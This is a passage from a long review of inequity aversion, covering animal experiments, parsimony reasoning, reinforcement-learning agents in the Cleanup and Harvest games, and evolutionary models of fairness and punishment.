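Brosnan and de Waal predicted that such animals would react more strongly while they were still choosing a mate. Brosnan cites some support from a 2016 marmoset study. Males responded more to inequity beside their mate than beside a stranger, perhaps because the pairs had no offspring with them, but females showed no such difference. However, the study compared mates with strangers, not pairs with and without young. A stranger should also be easier to leave than a mate, so the partner-choice argument seems to predict the opposite result.

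Chimpanzees offer more straightforward support. Members of a group that had lived together for more than 30 years reacted much less to inequity than chimpanzees in a newer group. But the comparison involved only two groups, which may have differed in other ways.

#### Kea, crows and other birds

Kea are New Zealand parrots that live in complex social groups but do not seem to cooperate much in the wild, so the hypothesis predicts no inequity aversion. Heaney, Gray and Taylor (2017), in *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion*, tested four young males. The birds handed back a piece of wood for a peanut while a partner got either a peanut or a food they liked better. They exchanged just as readily when the partner got the better food, and when it got a peanut without working.

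The kea stopped more often when they got nothing, as dogs do. They abandoned an average of 29 of 50 trials beside a rewarded partner and 24 when alone. The difference was not significant (p = 0.066), but the test statistic implies that all four birds gave up more often beside the partner. With four birds, an exact version of this test could not have reached the 5% threshold whatever they did. The result is therefore not firm evidence that kea lack the trait.

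The social life of kea is also hard to classify. Heaney and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of kea hunting shearwater chicks together. Captive kea have solved a task that requires two birds to pull a string together, and they tended to be less willing to try again after an unequal reward.

The 28 grey parrots and macaws in Ritov's dataset showed no inequity aversion. Nine Goffin's cockatoos reacted to unequal effort but not to unequal food, which is roughly the opposite of what Brosnan reports for primates.

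Crows and ravens have the best-known positive result among birds. They handed back a stone less often when a partner got better food, or got food without working. But as Heaney and colleagues point out, they handed it back even less often when they had no partner and were shown better food than they received. This looks more like disappointment than inequity aversion. New Caledonian crows kept passing stones to a partner that used them to release food for both birds, even when the partner got more.

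### Comparing dog breeds

Comparing breeds within one species avoids some of these problems, since a task probably means much the same to a collie as to a husky. In *No evidence for a relationship between breed cooperativeness and inequity aversion*, McGetrick, Brucks and colleagues (2020) used the paw task to test 12 dogs from "cooperative worker" breeds and 12 from "independent worker" breeds. The first group included border collies and Labrador retrievers, which were bred to work in close visual contact with people. The second included Siberian huskies and shiba inus, which work more on their own. If selection for cooperation strengthens inequity aversion, the first group should have reacted more strongly.

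Overall, the dogs gave their paw less often when only their partner was rewarded than when both were rewarded or when they worked alone without a reward. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between cooperative and independent breeds. Unequal treatment seemed to discourage cooperative breeds more when compared with working alone, but independent breeds more when compared with equal rewards.

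Afterwards, the researchers put down a bowl of sausage for both dogs. Cooperative breeds spent less time eating together after unequal treatment than after equal treatment, and independent breeds showed no such change. This difference is weak support for the hypothesis, because the independent breeds' median time eating together was zero seconds and could hardly have fallen.

The experiment could have missed a real difference. Many cooperative dogs gave their paw the maximum 30 times in both comparison conditions, so the researchers could not see how much longer they would have continued. McGetrick and colleagues also question the breed categories, because all these dogs were bred to work for or with humans. And the hypothesis mainly concerns cooperation with the partner who gets the other share. In this task that partner was a dog, and huskies, which count as independent, pull sleds in teams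 with other dogs. The result is therefore weak evidence against the cooperation hypothesis, though it does remove what could have been unusually direct support for it.

### A parsimony count

Biologists can compare possible histories of a trait by *parsimony*. They count how often the trait must have appeared or disappeared in each history, and prefer the one with the fewest changes. A count across nine species shows how much the answer depends on how we interpret the experiments. Each species scores 1 if any study has reported inequity aversion in it, and 0 otherwise.

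| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Apes and macaques | Human 1, chimpanzee 1, orangutan 0, macaque 1 |
| American monkeys | Capuchin 1, squirrel monkey 0, owl monkey 0 |
| Other mammals | Rat 1, dog 1 |

Humans and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives on this tree, followed by orangutans and then macaques. Capuchins are closer to squirrel monkeys than to owl monkeys. Rats are closer to the primates than dogs are.

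If the common ancestor of all nine species had inequity aversion, only three changes are needed, with orangutans, squirrel monkeys and owl monkeys each losing it. If the ancestor lacked it, at least five changes are needed. For example, it could have evolved separately in dogs, rats, capuchins, macaques and the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Parsimony therefore favours inheritance from the common ancestor.

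If dogs were responding to food going out of reach and rats were attracted to uneaten pellets, both species score 0 and the counts reverse.

| Scoring | Changes if the ancestor had the trait | Changes if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and rat both 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One of them 1, the other 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog and rat both 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Only humans 1 | 3 | 1 |

The dog and rat scores matter because those lineages branch off near the base of the evolutionary tree. Doubts about the control condition in a paw task can therefore change the conclusion about an ancestor that lived tens of millions of years ago. If only humans have the trait, a single recent gain is enough to explain the pattern.

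The count also weights gains and losses of a trait equally. If a gain counts as two changes and a loss as one, both histories total five even when dogs and rats score 0, and nobody knows the right weighting for inequity aversion.

### What the count ignores

A score of 1 covers quite different behaviour in capuchins, dogs and rats. In *Behavioral Responses to Inequity in Reward Distribution and Working Effort*, Wascher and Bugnyar (2013) suggest that other mammals may have a different form of inequity aversion from primates, because dogs do not respond to differences in food quality. If so, giving both groups a 1 treats two traits that may have evolved separately as the same trait.

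The rule also means that the more often a species is studied, the more likely it is to score 1. If each study has a 5% chance of a false positive, a species tested twice has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a species tested six times has about a 26% chance. Chimpanzees score 1 even though Ritov and colleagues found no effect when they pooled six chimpanzee studies.

A score of 0 is uncertain too, because most experiments measure whether an animal will give up food, not whether it notices that another animal got more. An animal may dislike unequal treatment but like its own food too much to refuse it. Brosnan cites a capuchin study in which the monkeys refused only low-value rewards, whatever their partner received.

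Researchers have at least as much leeway in scoring cooperation. Ritov and colleagues point out that the hypothesis does not specify how much cooperation is enough. Gorillas cooperate with non-kin, yet researchers have counted their lack of response to inequity as support because they cooperate less than chimpanzees. If gorillas had responded, researchers could have cited their cooperation as the explanation. A fairer test would rank species by cooperation before anyone knew how they reacted to inequity. Brosnan and de Waal suggest one such comparison, predicting that cats, which hunt alone, will be less sensitive to unequal rewards than dogs.

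Nine species are also a tiny sample of mammals, and adding bonobos doesn't settle whether inequity aversion was inherited from a common ancestor or evolved separately. Radovanović and colleagues argue that if bonobos have the trait and chimpanzees lack it, humans and bonobos probably evolved it separately. But if gorillas and orangutans also lack it, it could instead have evolved once, in the common ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and bonobos, and then been lost in chimpanzees. Both histories require two changes, so parsimony alone doesn't favor either.

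### Conserved, convergent or human only

The case for inheritance is strongest for a general reaction to disappointing rewards. Brosnan and de Waal note that some species that do not respond to inequity still react when a reward is worse than they expected. Mammals may have inherited this reaction from a distant ancestor, but the use of a partner's reward to set the expectation could be more recent. This would explain how Brosnan and de Waal can describe the emotions behind fairness as rooted in our primate background and also argue that cooperation shaped the response to inequity. A reaction to disappointing rewards is not fairness, though, since many reinforcement learners react similarly without any reason to respond to what another agent receives.

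Evidence for convergent evolution would be most persuasive if distantly related species that cooperate showed inequity aversion and their less cooperative relatives did not. Comparisons of capuchins with squirrel monkeys and of chimpanzees with orangutans roughly fit this pattern, and crows and ravens could add a separate origin far from the mammals. Repeated evolution is also plausible because any animal that can choose its partners may benefit from noticing which ones exploit it. But no two clearly independent origins have been established yet. The crow, raven and chimpanzee results may reflect disappointment rather than inequity aversion, the capuchin evidence is inconsistent, and the bonobo result could reflect an origin shared with humans.

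Inequity aversion may be unique to humans. The pooled refusal data gave no clear sign that other animals dislike getting less than a partner, but in every society researchers have tested, some children as young as four give up rewards to avoid getting less than another child. Ritov and colleagues suggest that other animals may divide food by dominance instead, or may lack the ability or motivation to compare how two individuals are treated. The human-only hypothesis fits the refusal experiments best, but it is less secure for other kinds of task, and the later bonobo results count against it. Even if only humans have the trait, it would be hard to say why, because humans differ from chimpanzees in language, culture and how much they depend on one another, and a single origin does not reveal which of these differences mattered.

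## Inequity aversion written into the reward, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind used two games, Cleanup and Harvest, to test how their inequity-averse agents affect a group. Later researchers have reused the games and compared the 2018 formula with alternatives. The formula has helped some groups a great deal and left others worse off than if their agents had been selfish.

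### The Cleanup and Harvest games

In both games, five agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. Each agent sees only the 15-by-15 area of squares around itself. It can also fire a beam to fine another agent, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other agent's.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate river is clean enough. Waste appears in the river on about half of all steps until it covers 40% of the water, at which point no apples grow. Each game starts just past that point, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent does best if the others clean.

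In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. On each step, an empty square has a 0.5% chance of growing an apple if there is one apple within two squares, 2% if there are two and 5% if there are three or more. An agent that eats the last apple in an area gets a reward of 1 immediately, but apples stop growing back there for everyone.

To check that these are social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect, for example by removing their ability to clean. Defectors earned more than cooperators in the same group, but groups of cooperators did better than groups of defectors.

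Agents rewarded only for the apples they collected themselves failed to cooperate in either game. An agent gains little by cooperating alone, and the harm from defecting comes long after the act, so agents rarely learn by trial and error that defecting caused it.

### The modified reward

The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares final payoffs, but agents in these games earn their apples at different times. If the formula compared rewards step by step, an agent would seem to be ahead of everyone each time it ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a *trace*, a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

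e_j(t) = γλ · e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

Here r_j(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, and λ makes the trace fade faster. Agent i then learns from this modified reward:

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

N is the number of agents, and each sum runs over all the other agents. The last term here compares the agent's own trace with each other agent's, correcting a misprint in the original paper. Every agent can observe all the traces.

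The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and agents A, B and D have just eaten an apple.

| Agent | Trace before | Reward now | Trace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4.6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is 1.8 behind B, which lowers its reward by 5/4 × 1.8 = 2.25. It is ahead of C, D and E by a total of 5.6, which lowers its reward by another 0.05/4 × 5.6 = 0.07. Its modified reward is 1 − 2.25 − 0.07 = −1.32, even though it has just eaten. Eating was still the better choice, because without the apple A would have been further behind B and its modified reward would have been about −3.53.

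These weights are not directly comparable with the human averages. An apple adds 1 to the trace now, 0.9 on the next step, 0.81 on the one after, and so on, for a total of 10. An agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses about 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for each extra apple, as if β were 0.5 in a game played once. By the same reasoning, α acts more like 50, about a hundred times the human average. If β were greater than 0.1, an agent in the lead would do better not to eat another apple.

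### Which aversion solves which game

Hughes and colleagues tested the two kinds of inequity aversion separately, and each worked best in a different game.

| | Dislike of being ahead | Dislike of being behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement if most agents have it | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent out of five |

In Cleanup, when all five agents lost reward for being ahead, two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. Cleaning grows apples for the others, so an agent that is ahead can use it to shrink its lead. Cleaning does not help an agent that is behind catch up. That agent can fine the others, but fines do not make cleaning more rewarding.

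A simple model in the same paper helps explain why most of the group must dislike being ahead. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d larger. If a fraction f of the group cooperates, a defector is ahead of the average by f(d − c), and its modified payoff is d − βf(d − c). This is less than c only if βf is greater than 1, which requires β to be above 1 and enough others to cooperate already. Fehr and Schmidt thought a β above 1 was implausible in people. In the games, the total penalty also depends on how long the trace lasts. With β at 0.05, the total is 0.5 if γλ is 0.9 and 1.25 if γλ is 0.96.

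Agents that dislike being ahead are also easy to exploit, because a selfish agent can eat while they clean. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this, and a reviewer of their paper asked whether it made the design a bad idea for anyone who controls only some of the agents.

In Harvest, an agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine agents that take too much. With γλ at 0.9, an agent that eats on every step has a trace close to 10. If there are five agents, an agent with a trace of zero loses 12.5 reward per step from comparing itself with that agent. Imposing a fine reduces its own reward by 1 and lowers the other agent's trace to −40. Even if the fined agent keeps eating, its trace takes about 16 steps to rise above zero. Fining therefore benefits the agent quickly, even if it has learned nothing about how apples grow back. The others learn to hold back because taking too much now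 brings a prompt fine.

This solution is wasteful because each fine takes as much reward from the group as 51 apples would add. Hughes and colleagues called it grossly inefficient and compared it with laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishing one another.

The researchers also delayed the inequality penalty, and its benefit disappeared in both games. This supports their explanation that the penalty works because it comes when an agent takes too much, before the apples run out. But the experiment did not test a prompt penalty for overharvesting that involved no comparison with other agents, which might work just as well.

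### The apple games and the source of the preference

Three smaller games tested the preference more directly. Two agents were in separate rooms with apples and could affect each other only by pressing a button.

| Game | Starting apples | What the button does | Which agents pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | All in the left room | Left agent sends its remaining apples to the right room | Those that disliked being ahead |
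| Give | Twice as many on the left | Left agent adds apples to the right room at no cost to itself | Those that disliked being ahead |
| Take | Twice as many on the left | Right agent destroys the left agent's remaining apples | Those that disliked being behind |

Selfish agents never pressed the button. The Dictate game is the clearest test because pressing the button there can only reduce an agent's own supply of apples, and the other agent cannot reciprocate. An animal that pressed such a button would provide better evidence of a fairness preference than any capuchin, dog or rat has so far.

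For these agents, however, the result was nearly guaranteed, because the designers had defined their reward so that equality could raise it. The apple games confirm that the agents learned to act on the preference they were given. The larger games show that the preference can help a group, but they don't show that learners would acquire it by themselves. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolving reinforcement learners would develop it.

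One reviewer noted that any claim about evolution would need the payoffs of each type of agent in mixed groups, since selection acts on those payoffs. This could be a problem in Harvest, where a lone agent that dislikes being behind gives up reward to impose every fine, while the whole group benefits.

The agents could also reduce another's payoff, which the capuchins in the token experiments could not do. This ability sustains cooperation in Harvest.

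### Wanting equality or wanting others to do well

A group in which nobody has anything is perfectly equal, so a dislike of inequality does not by itself give agents a reason to produce anything. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, studied a preference that illustrates this, giving each agent a target angle for the division of rewards. A target of 0° means everything goes to the agent itself, 45° means its reward equals the others' average, and 90° means everything goes to the others. The agent's reward falls in proportion to the difference between the target and actual angles.

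The agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The equality score runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
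|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups in which every agent was trained to equalize rewards earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Their target depends only on the ratio of rewards, so one apple each meets it as well as a hundred each. The 2018 formula uses a different penalty, so this result does not show that it would fail in the same way. McKee and colleagues also chose the strength of their penalty by testing populations with a 90° target, so it may not have suited agents trained to equalize rewards.

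When all the agents were fully altruistic, some still had to eat the apples, so a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for them. This produced high returns and low equality.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps, because the typical agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones (a median of 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But the best mixed populations averaged 75°, and no uniform population was tested at 75°. At 45°, the only average tested in both kinds of population, mixing made little difference in Cleanup, and mixed and uniform populations had overlapping returns in HarvestPatch. The higher returns may therefore come more from a high average than from variety.

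Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others with concern for equality in a single formula. Their paper appeared online only in July 2026. For two agents, the formula is:

u = (a · R_self^ρ + (1 − a) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the reward each agent has yet to collect, whereas the 2018 traces use past rewards. The weight a measures selfishness. When ρ = 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ give more importance to equality.

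The Cleanup experiments used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, and made the game harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. With the new formula, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten with the 2018 formula. Pairs using the new formula collected 0.31 apples per step, compared with 0.14 for the 2018 formula and 0.12 for selfish agents. In the normal version of the game, both agents cleaned in six runs with the new formula and three with the 2018 formula.

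With these settings, the preference is more generous than fair. An agent dividing 20 apples would ideally keep about five and give away 15, whereas the 2018 formula never makes an agent prefer having less than others. When Wei and colleagues varied the weights separately, more altruism led to more cleaning. A stronger concern for equality spread the apples and the work more evenly but had little effect on total cleaning.

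In Harvest, agents using the new formula collected 0.72 apples per step, selfish agents 0.49 and agents using the 2018 formula 0.43. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the gap between the selfish agents and those using the 2018 formula is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Agents that cannot earn the same

The 2018 formula treats any gap in rewards as unfair, even if the agents behave identically. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some agents can earn more than others. In a ten-agent version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 for each apple and five got 1.5. Agents could remove a rival from the game for 25 steps, rather than fine it.

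With the 2018 formula, the low earners stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. To match a high earner's reward, a low earner would have had to collect three apples for every one the high earner took. Standing still does not narrow the gap either, so this looks like a failure to learn. The penalty for being behind was probably so large that the half point from an apple had little effect.

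Demir and colleagues made three changes. They rescaled each agent's trace to run from 0 at the lowest level it had reached to 1 at the highest. If a low earner's trace is 2.5 on a range of 0 to 5 and a high earner's is 7.5 on a range of 0 to 15, both score 0.5 and neither counts as ahead. They also gave some types of agent stronger social penalties, especially those with more influence on the game. Finally, agents learned about distant agents from those nearby, instead of having constant access to everyone's traces.

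With these changes, both types collected apples, and they attacked each other less. In a separate two-player game where taking the other agent's coins hurts that agent, the revised agents learned to collect only their own. The 2018 formula had produced some cooperation in this game, but the agent with the higher rewards did not learn to cooperate well.

Because the rescaling depends on an agent's own history, an agent that has always done badly can appear as well off as one that has always done well. The researchers also had to choose the penalty strengths by hand for each game and type of agent.

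Agents with inequity aversion also struggled when they started from unequal positions. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) placed two of four agents near the apples and two further away. Agents with inequity aversion failed to learn Cleanup and did poorly in Harvest, though in Harvest they divided their few apples more evenly than agents trained by any of the six other methods. The formula in their paper compares rewards within a single step, without traces. If Kim and Sycara trained the agents that way, their version was probably weaker than the original.

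Their own method changes how agents learn from the reward, not the reward itself. When an agent's interests conflict with the group's, the agent improves whichever is doing worse, its own return or the group average, in a way that should not reduce the other. In Cleanup, this divided returns much more evenly than inequity aversion did, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

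When agents differ, "fair" could mean equal rewards, equal effort or an equal share of what each could have earned. Designers who choose different definitions may build agents that cannot agree on a division. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues found a related problem in games with more than one cooperative outcome, where several methods for achieving cooperation failed when the agents had trained separately. Agents that learn together, as in the 2018 experiments, can at least adapt to one another.

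### Estimating what others receive

The 2018 formula gives each agent the exact rewards of every other agent, which would often be unrealistic outside a simulation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, hid those rewards. Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applied the same model to the other agents' observations and actions, which it could still see, to estimate their rewards.

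In one version, agents also estimated how much another agent was about to earn. This matters in Cleanup because an agent that has just cleaned the river may look poor even though apples will soon grow for it. The table gives the average number of apples a group collected, with the poorest agent's share in brackets.

| Group size | Selfish agents | 2018 formula with true rewards | Estimated rewards with look-ahead |
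|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 (48) | 820 (216) | 664 (160) |
| 5 | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| 7 | 313 (5) | 345 (11) | 1,006 (100) |

The five-agent result supports the original finding, since the 2018 formula nearly quadrupled the harvest. With seven agents, the formula did hardly better than selfish agents, even though Mohamed and colleagues had adjusted the weights for each group size. When they strengthened the penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating apples, as we would expect if the penalty for each apple exceeded its reward for the agent in the lead.

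The look-ahead explains much of the new method's advantage. Without it, the five-agent groups collected only about half as much, less than agents using the true rewards did. The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only the 15-by-15 window used in 2018, because they misjudged the prospects of agents outside it.

Purely altruistic agents with access to the true rewards collected even more, about 1,530 apples in groups of five, but their poorest member got nothing. The inequity-averse agents with look-ahead collected about 12% fewer apples than the altruistic agents, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate a fifth of the apples.

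In a seven-agent version of Harvest, groups using the 2018 formula did far worse than selfish groups. Selfish groups earned an average of 211, while inequity-averse groups with the true rewards averaged −1,935. Only fines can push the total below zero, and each fine lowers the group's total by 51, so the inequity-averse groups must have averaged at least 38 fines per game. The results varied enormously between runs, so a few groups that fined each other very often probably account for much of the loss.

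The formula suggests how such feuds could start. Suppose seven agents have the 2018 weights and traces near zero, and one of them is fined. That agent is now 50 behind each of the others and loses 250 per step. Fining one of them back lowers its reward by 1 but reduces that loss by about 42 on the next step alone, and the new victim then has the same reason to retaliate. A lone inequity-averse agent among selfish ones, as in the 2018 experiment, does not face this danger, because the agents it fines have no built-in reason to fine it back.

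## Letting selection choose the preference, 2000 to 2026

In the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, programmers set how much each agent disliked inequality. If some animals dislike unequal rewards, evolution or learning must have produced that dislike. Researchers have simulated evolution by giving agents heritable traits and letting the most successful agents reproduce. In different models, selection has produced fair offers, punishment of free riders, altruism, spite and, in one case, a dislike of having less than others. The result depends largely on whom the agents meet and what they know about one another.

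### Reputation and fair offers

In *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) simulated players that each inherited two numbers, the share they offered as proposer and the smallest share they accepted as responder. Players that earned more left more offspring, which copied their parent's numbers with small random changes. When players had no information about one another, they evolved to offer and demand almost nothing.

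A simpler version with only two possible offers explains why. Suppose the sum is $10, the high offer is $4 and the low offer is $1. In a population where everyone offers $4 and rejects $1, a "soft" player who offers $4 but would accept $1 does as well as the others, because nobody offers her $1. Soft players can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than two-thirds of the population, low offers spread, because a proposer who offers $1 keeps $9 more than two-thirds of the time and so averages more than the $6 she would keep by offering $4.

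Soft players earn less than firm ones if proposers sometimes learn that a responder has accepted a low offer before and offer her less as a result. Selection then removes soft players before they are common enough to make low offers profitable, even if the chance of being found out is small. This possibility of being found out doesn't guarantee fairness, because a population that starts with mostly low offers can stay that way. If proposers offer soft responders 50 cents less on average, players who offer and accept $1 will displace fair ones only if they start out as more than 65% of the two groups combined.

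In the full simulation, 100 players each played about 50 rounds in each role per generation, and a fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer. As this fraction grew, both offers and demands rose towards half the sum.

Offers stopped at half because Nowak and colleagues imposed a rule that no player could demand more as a responder than it would keep for itself as a proposer. Without this rule, well-informed proposers end up offering almost everything, because a responder gains by being known to reject anything less. Reputation therefore explains why responders get more than a tiny share, but not why they get an equal one.

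The players also have no preference for equality, since they don't compare payoffs. A player who rejects a low offer makes up the loss through better offers later. The commitment explanation of capuchin refusals relies on the same kind of reputation. According to *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, this mechanism can still work when proposers have to pay to find out how a responder has behaved.

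Fairer offers can also evolve without reputation. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution*, treated proposers and responders as two species on a grid. Weak selection generally favoured fair strategies. Under stronger selection, fairer strategies evolved more readily when players dealt only with their neighbours.

### Punishment and the dislike of being behind

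Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, started from laboratory experiments by Fehr and Gächter. Four people could each put money into a shared project, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit invested. Each unit therefore cost its investor 0.6 but earned the group a net 0.6. Afterwards, members could pay to punish one another, and each unit they spent took three from the person they punished. Members spent about 0.2 units on punishment for each unit by which another member's contribution fell short of their own. Someone who had put in 15 would typically spend 2 to take 6 from someone who had put in 5.

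The simulated agents began by contributing nothing and punishing nobody. Each had a propensity to punish, k, which is 0.2 in the human data. An agent that ran out of wealth died, and a newcomer with traits drawn from the surviving members of its group took its place. Agents also changed their own k by small random steps whenever they were dissatisfied. The rule for what counted as dissatisfaction was built in and was the same for everyone in a population.

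| An agent changes k when | Evolved punishment |
|---|---|
| It earns too little to cover its living costs | Very weak |
| It earns more or less than the others, beyond some tolerance | Varies with the tolerance, never matching people |
| It earns less than the others | Far above the human level |
| It earns at least as much for no more effort, or no more for at least as much effort | Far above the human level |
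| It earns no more than the others for at least as much effort | About 0.2, as in people |

The last rule is disadvantageous inequity aversion in a sense that takes effort into account. Only this rule reproduced the spread of human punishment.

However, this model cannot explain where the dislike came from, because Hetzer and Sornette assumed the rules and let only contributions and punishment evolve. The rules also differ from the Fehr–Schmidt preference. An agent punishes anyone who contributed less and responds to unfair treatment only by changing how harshly it punishes, without trying to reduce inequality. Since k cannot fall below zero, repeated random changes will tend to push it up, so some of the difference between the rules may reflect how often each one triggers a change.

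The value of 0.2 may also be specific to this game. A free rider saves 0.6 by withholding a unit, and a single punisher with a k of 0.2 takes away exactly 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The break-even point would move with a different return on investment or cost of punishment.

#### When the rules compete

In *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, Hetzer and Sornette (2013) let selection act on the rules themselves. In each simulation, all agents started with the same rule, one of six that included a purely selfish one. Mutation then introduced disadvantageous inequity aversion, which took over in all six cases. This is the most direct evidence from these models that selection can produce a dislike of being behind.

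Two features of the model made this easier: agents lived in groups of four, and they had to keep up with the group's average to survive. An agent that gives up 1 unit to make another lose 3 lowers the group's total by 4 and its average by 1. The punisher also loses 1, so it does not fall behind the average. In a group of eight, the average would fall by only half a unit, and punishers would fall behind.

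The winning agents also changed their behaviour less often, which Hetzer and Sornette give as one reason for the agents' success, along with greater wealth and longer lives. Agents that kept their behaviour stable for reasons unrelated to fairness might have done just as well, but the competition included none.

Hetzer and Sornette (2013) used an expected-utility model instead in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment*. Groups settled into either defection or coordination, depending on which preferences predominated. This is some evidence that the earlier results don't depend entirely on random changes in k.

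### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists have studied which preferences survive selection. In their models, individuals inherit a preference and act on it, but reproduce according to the payoffs they actually receive. A preference that leads its owner to give up payoff can survive if other individuals see it and treat its owner differently because of it.

*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) illustrates this with two people who fish the same lake, each reducing what the other gains from fishing. Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, she subtracts half of the other's payoff from her own when deciding what to do. She fishes harder, and the selfish fisher, knowing this, cuts back. She earns 16.02 and he earns 14.98. Spiteful fishers therefore spread when they are rare, even though two of them fishing together earn only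 14.8 each.

The opposite happens in teamwork, where one person's effort makes the other's more productive. A person whose altruism is visible to a partner works harder, which encourages the partner to work harder too, so selection favours some altruism.

If nobody can see anyone else's preferences and partners meet at random, these advantages disappear. A large population whose members maximize their own payoffs can then resist any other continuous preference, unless the newcomers would behave the same way. The Fehr–Schmidt formula is continuous, so inequity aversion of this form cannot invade such a population if it changes what people do.

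Selection favours something else when partners resemble each other more than chance would predict. Let r measure this resemblance, from 0 for random meetings to 1 if individuals always meet their own type. With hidden preferences, Alger reports, selection favours people who maximize:

(1 − r) · w(x, y) + r · w(x, x)

Here w is the person's own payoff, x is her action and y is her partner's. The second term is what she would earn if her partner chose the same action as she did. At r = 0 she is selfish, and at r = 1 she considers only what would happen if everyone acted like her. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, she cooperates whatever her partner does if r is above 0.5, whereas an inequity-averse agent would still defect against a defector.

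#### Altruism that others can see

In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) simulated agents that know each other's preferences. Each agent inherits a weight δ (delta) between 0 and 1, and values an outcome at (1 − δ) times its own payoff plus δ times its partner's. Agents then play the equilibrium of the game in which these values replace the original payoffs.

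In the prisoner's dilemma, some weights produce *conditional cooperators*, which cooperate with partners altruistic enough to cooperate in return and defect against selfish ones. This rewards moderate altruism, since selfish agents mostly meet defection. When the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 5, cooperation evolved once the payoff for mutual cooperation exceeded 4.

The payoffs in the first section's table are less favourable. An agent needs a δ above (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4 to cooperate with a cooperator, but below (1 − 0)/5 = 0.2 to defect against a defector, so no δ does both. If mutual cooperation paid 4.5 instead of 3, the first threshold would fall to 0.1, and any δ between 0.1 and 0.2 would work.

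With the table's original payoffs, an inequity-averse agent with a β above 0.4 can be a conditional cooperator, but no altruist can. Salahshour and Couzin allowed only altruism to evolve, so their model doesn't show whether selection would have favoured altruism or inequity aversion.

### Selection among learning rules

The agents in those models find an equilibrium immediately, whereas reinforcement learners have to reach one by trial and error. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) asked which goal a learner should have if selection acts on what it eventually earns.

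Two players meet repeatedly and keep trying small changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. Under the alternative rule, a learner mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap between the players' payoffs when that gap is large, and mostly keeps changes that raise the pair's total when the payoffs are close.

In a game where each player could give up 1 so that the other gained 2, two selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation only about 6% of the time. When at least one player used the alternative rule, most pairs learned to cooperate. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the player using this rule tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. It can then find a strategy that rewards its partner for cooperating, and even a selfish partner learns to cooperate in response.

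The learner had to care about both equality and the total payoff. One that cared only about equality reached equal but low payoffs, much as Cleanup agents trained to equalize rewards earned almost nothing. One that cared only about the total was exploited by selfish partners.

The alternative rule won only if selection acted late enough. Selfish learning took over when McAvoy and colleagues compared payoffs after fewer than about 20 attempted changes, but the alternative rule took over when they compared them after about 60.

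It did not win in every game, either. In the "hero game", the players earn the most in total when they choose different actions, but one of them gets more than the other. Selfish learners reached the highest possible total, though they often shared it unequally. Selection acts on average payoffs, and across many pairs a selfish learner is as likely to get the larger share as the smaller one. Learning to take turns would make each pair more equal without raising the average, so selection would not favour it. Equality helped in the other games because it protected learners while they looked for more profitable arrangements.

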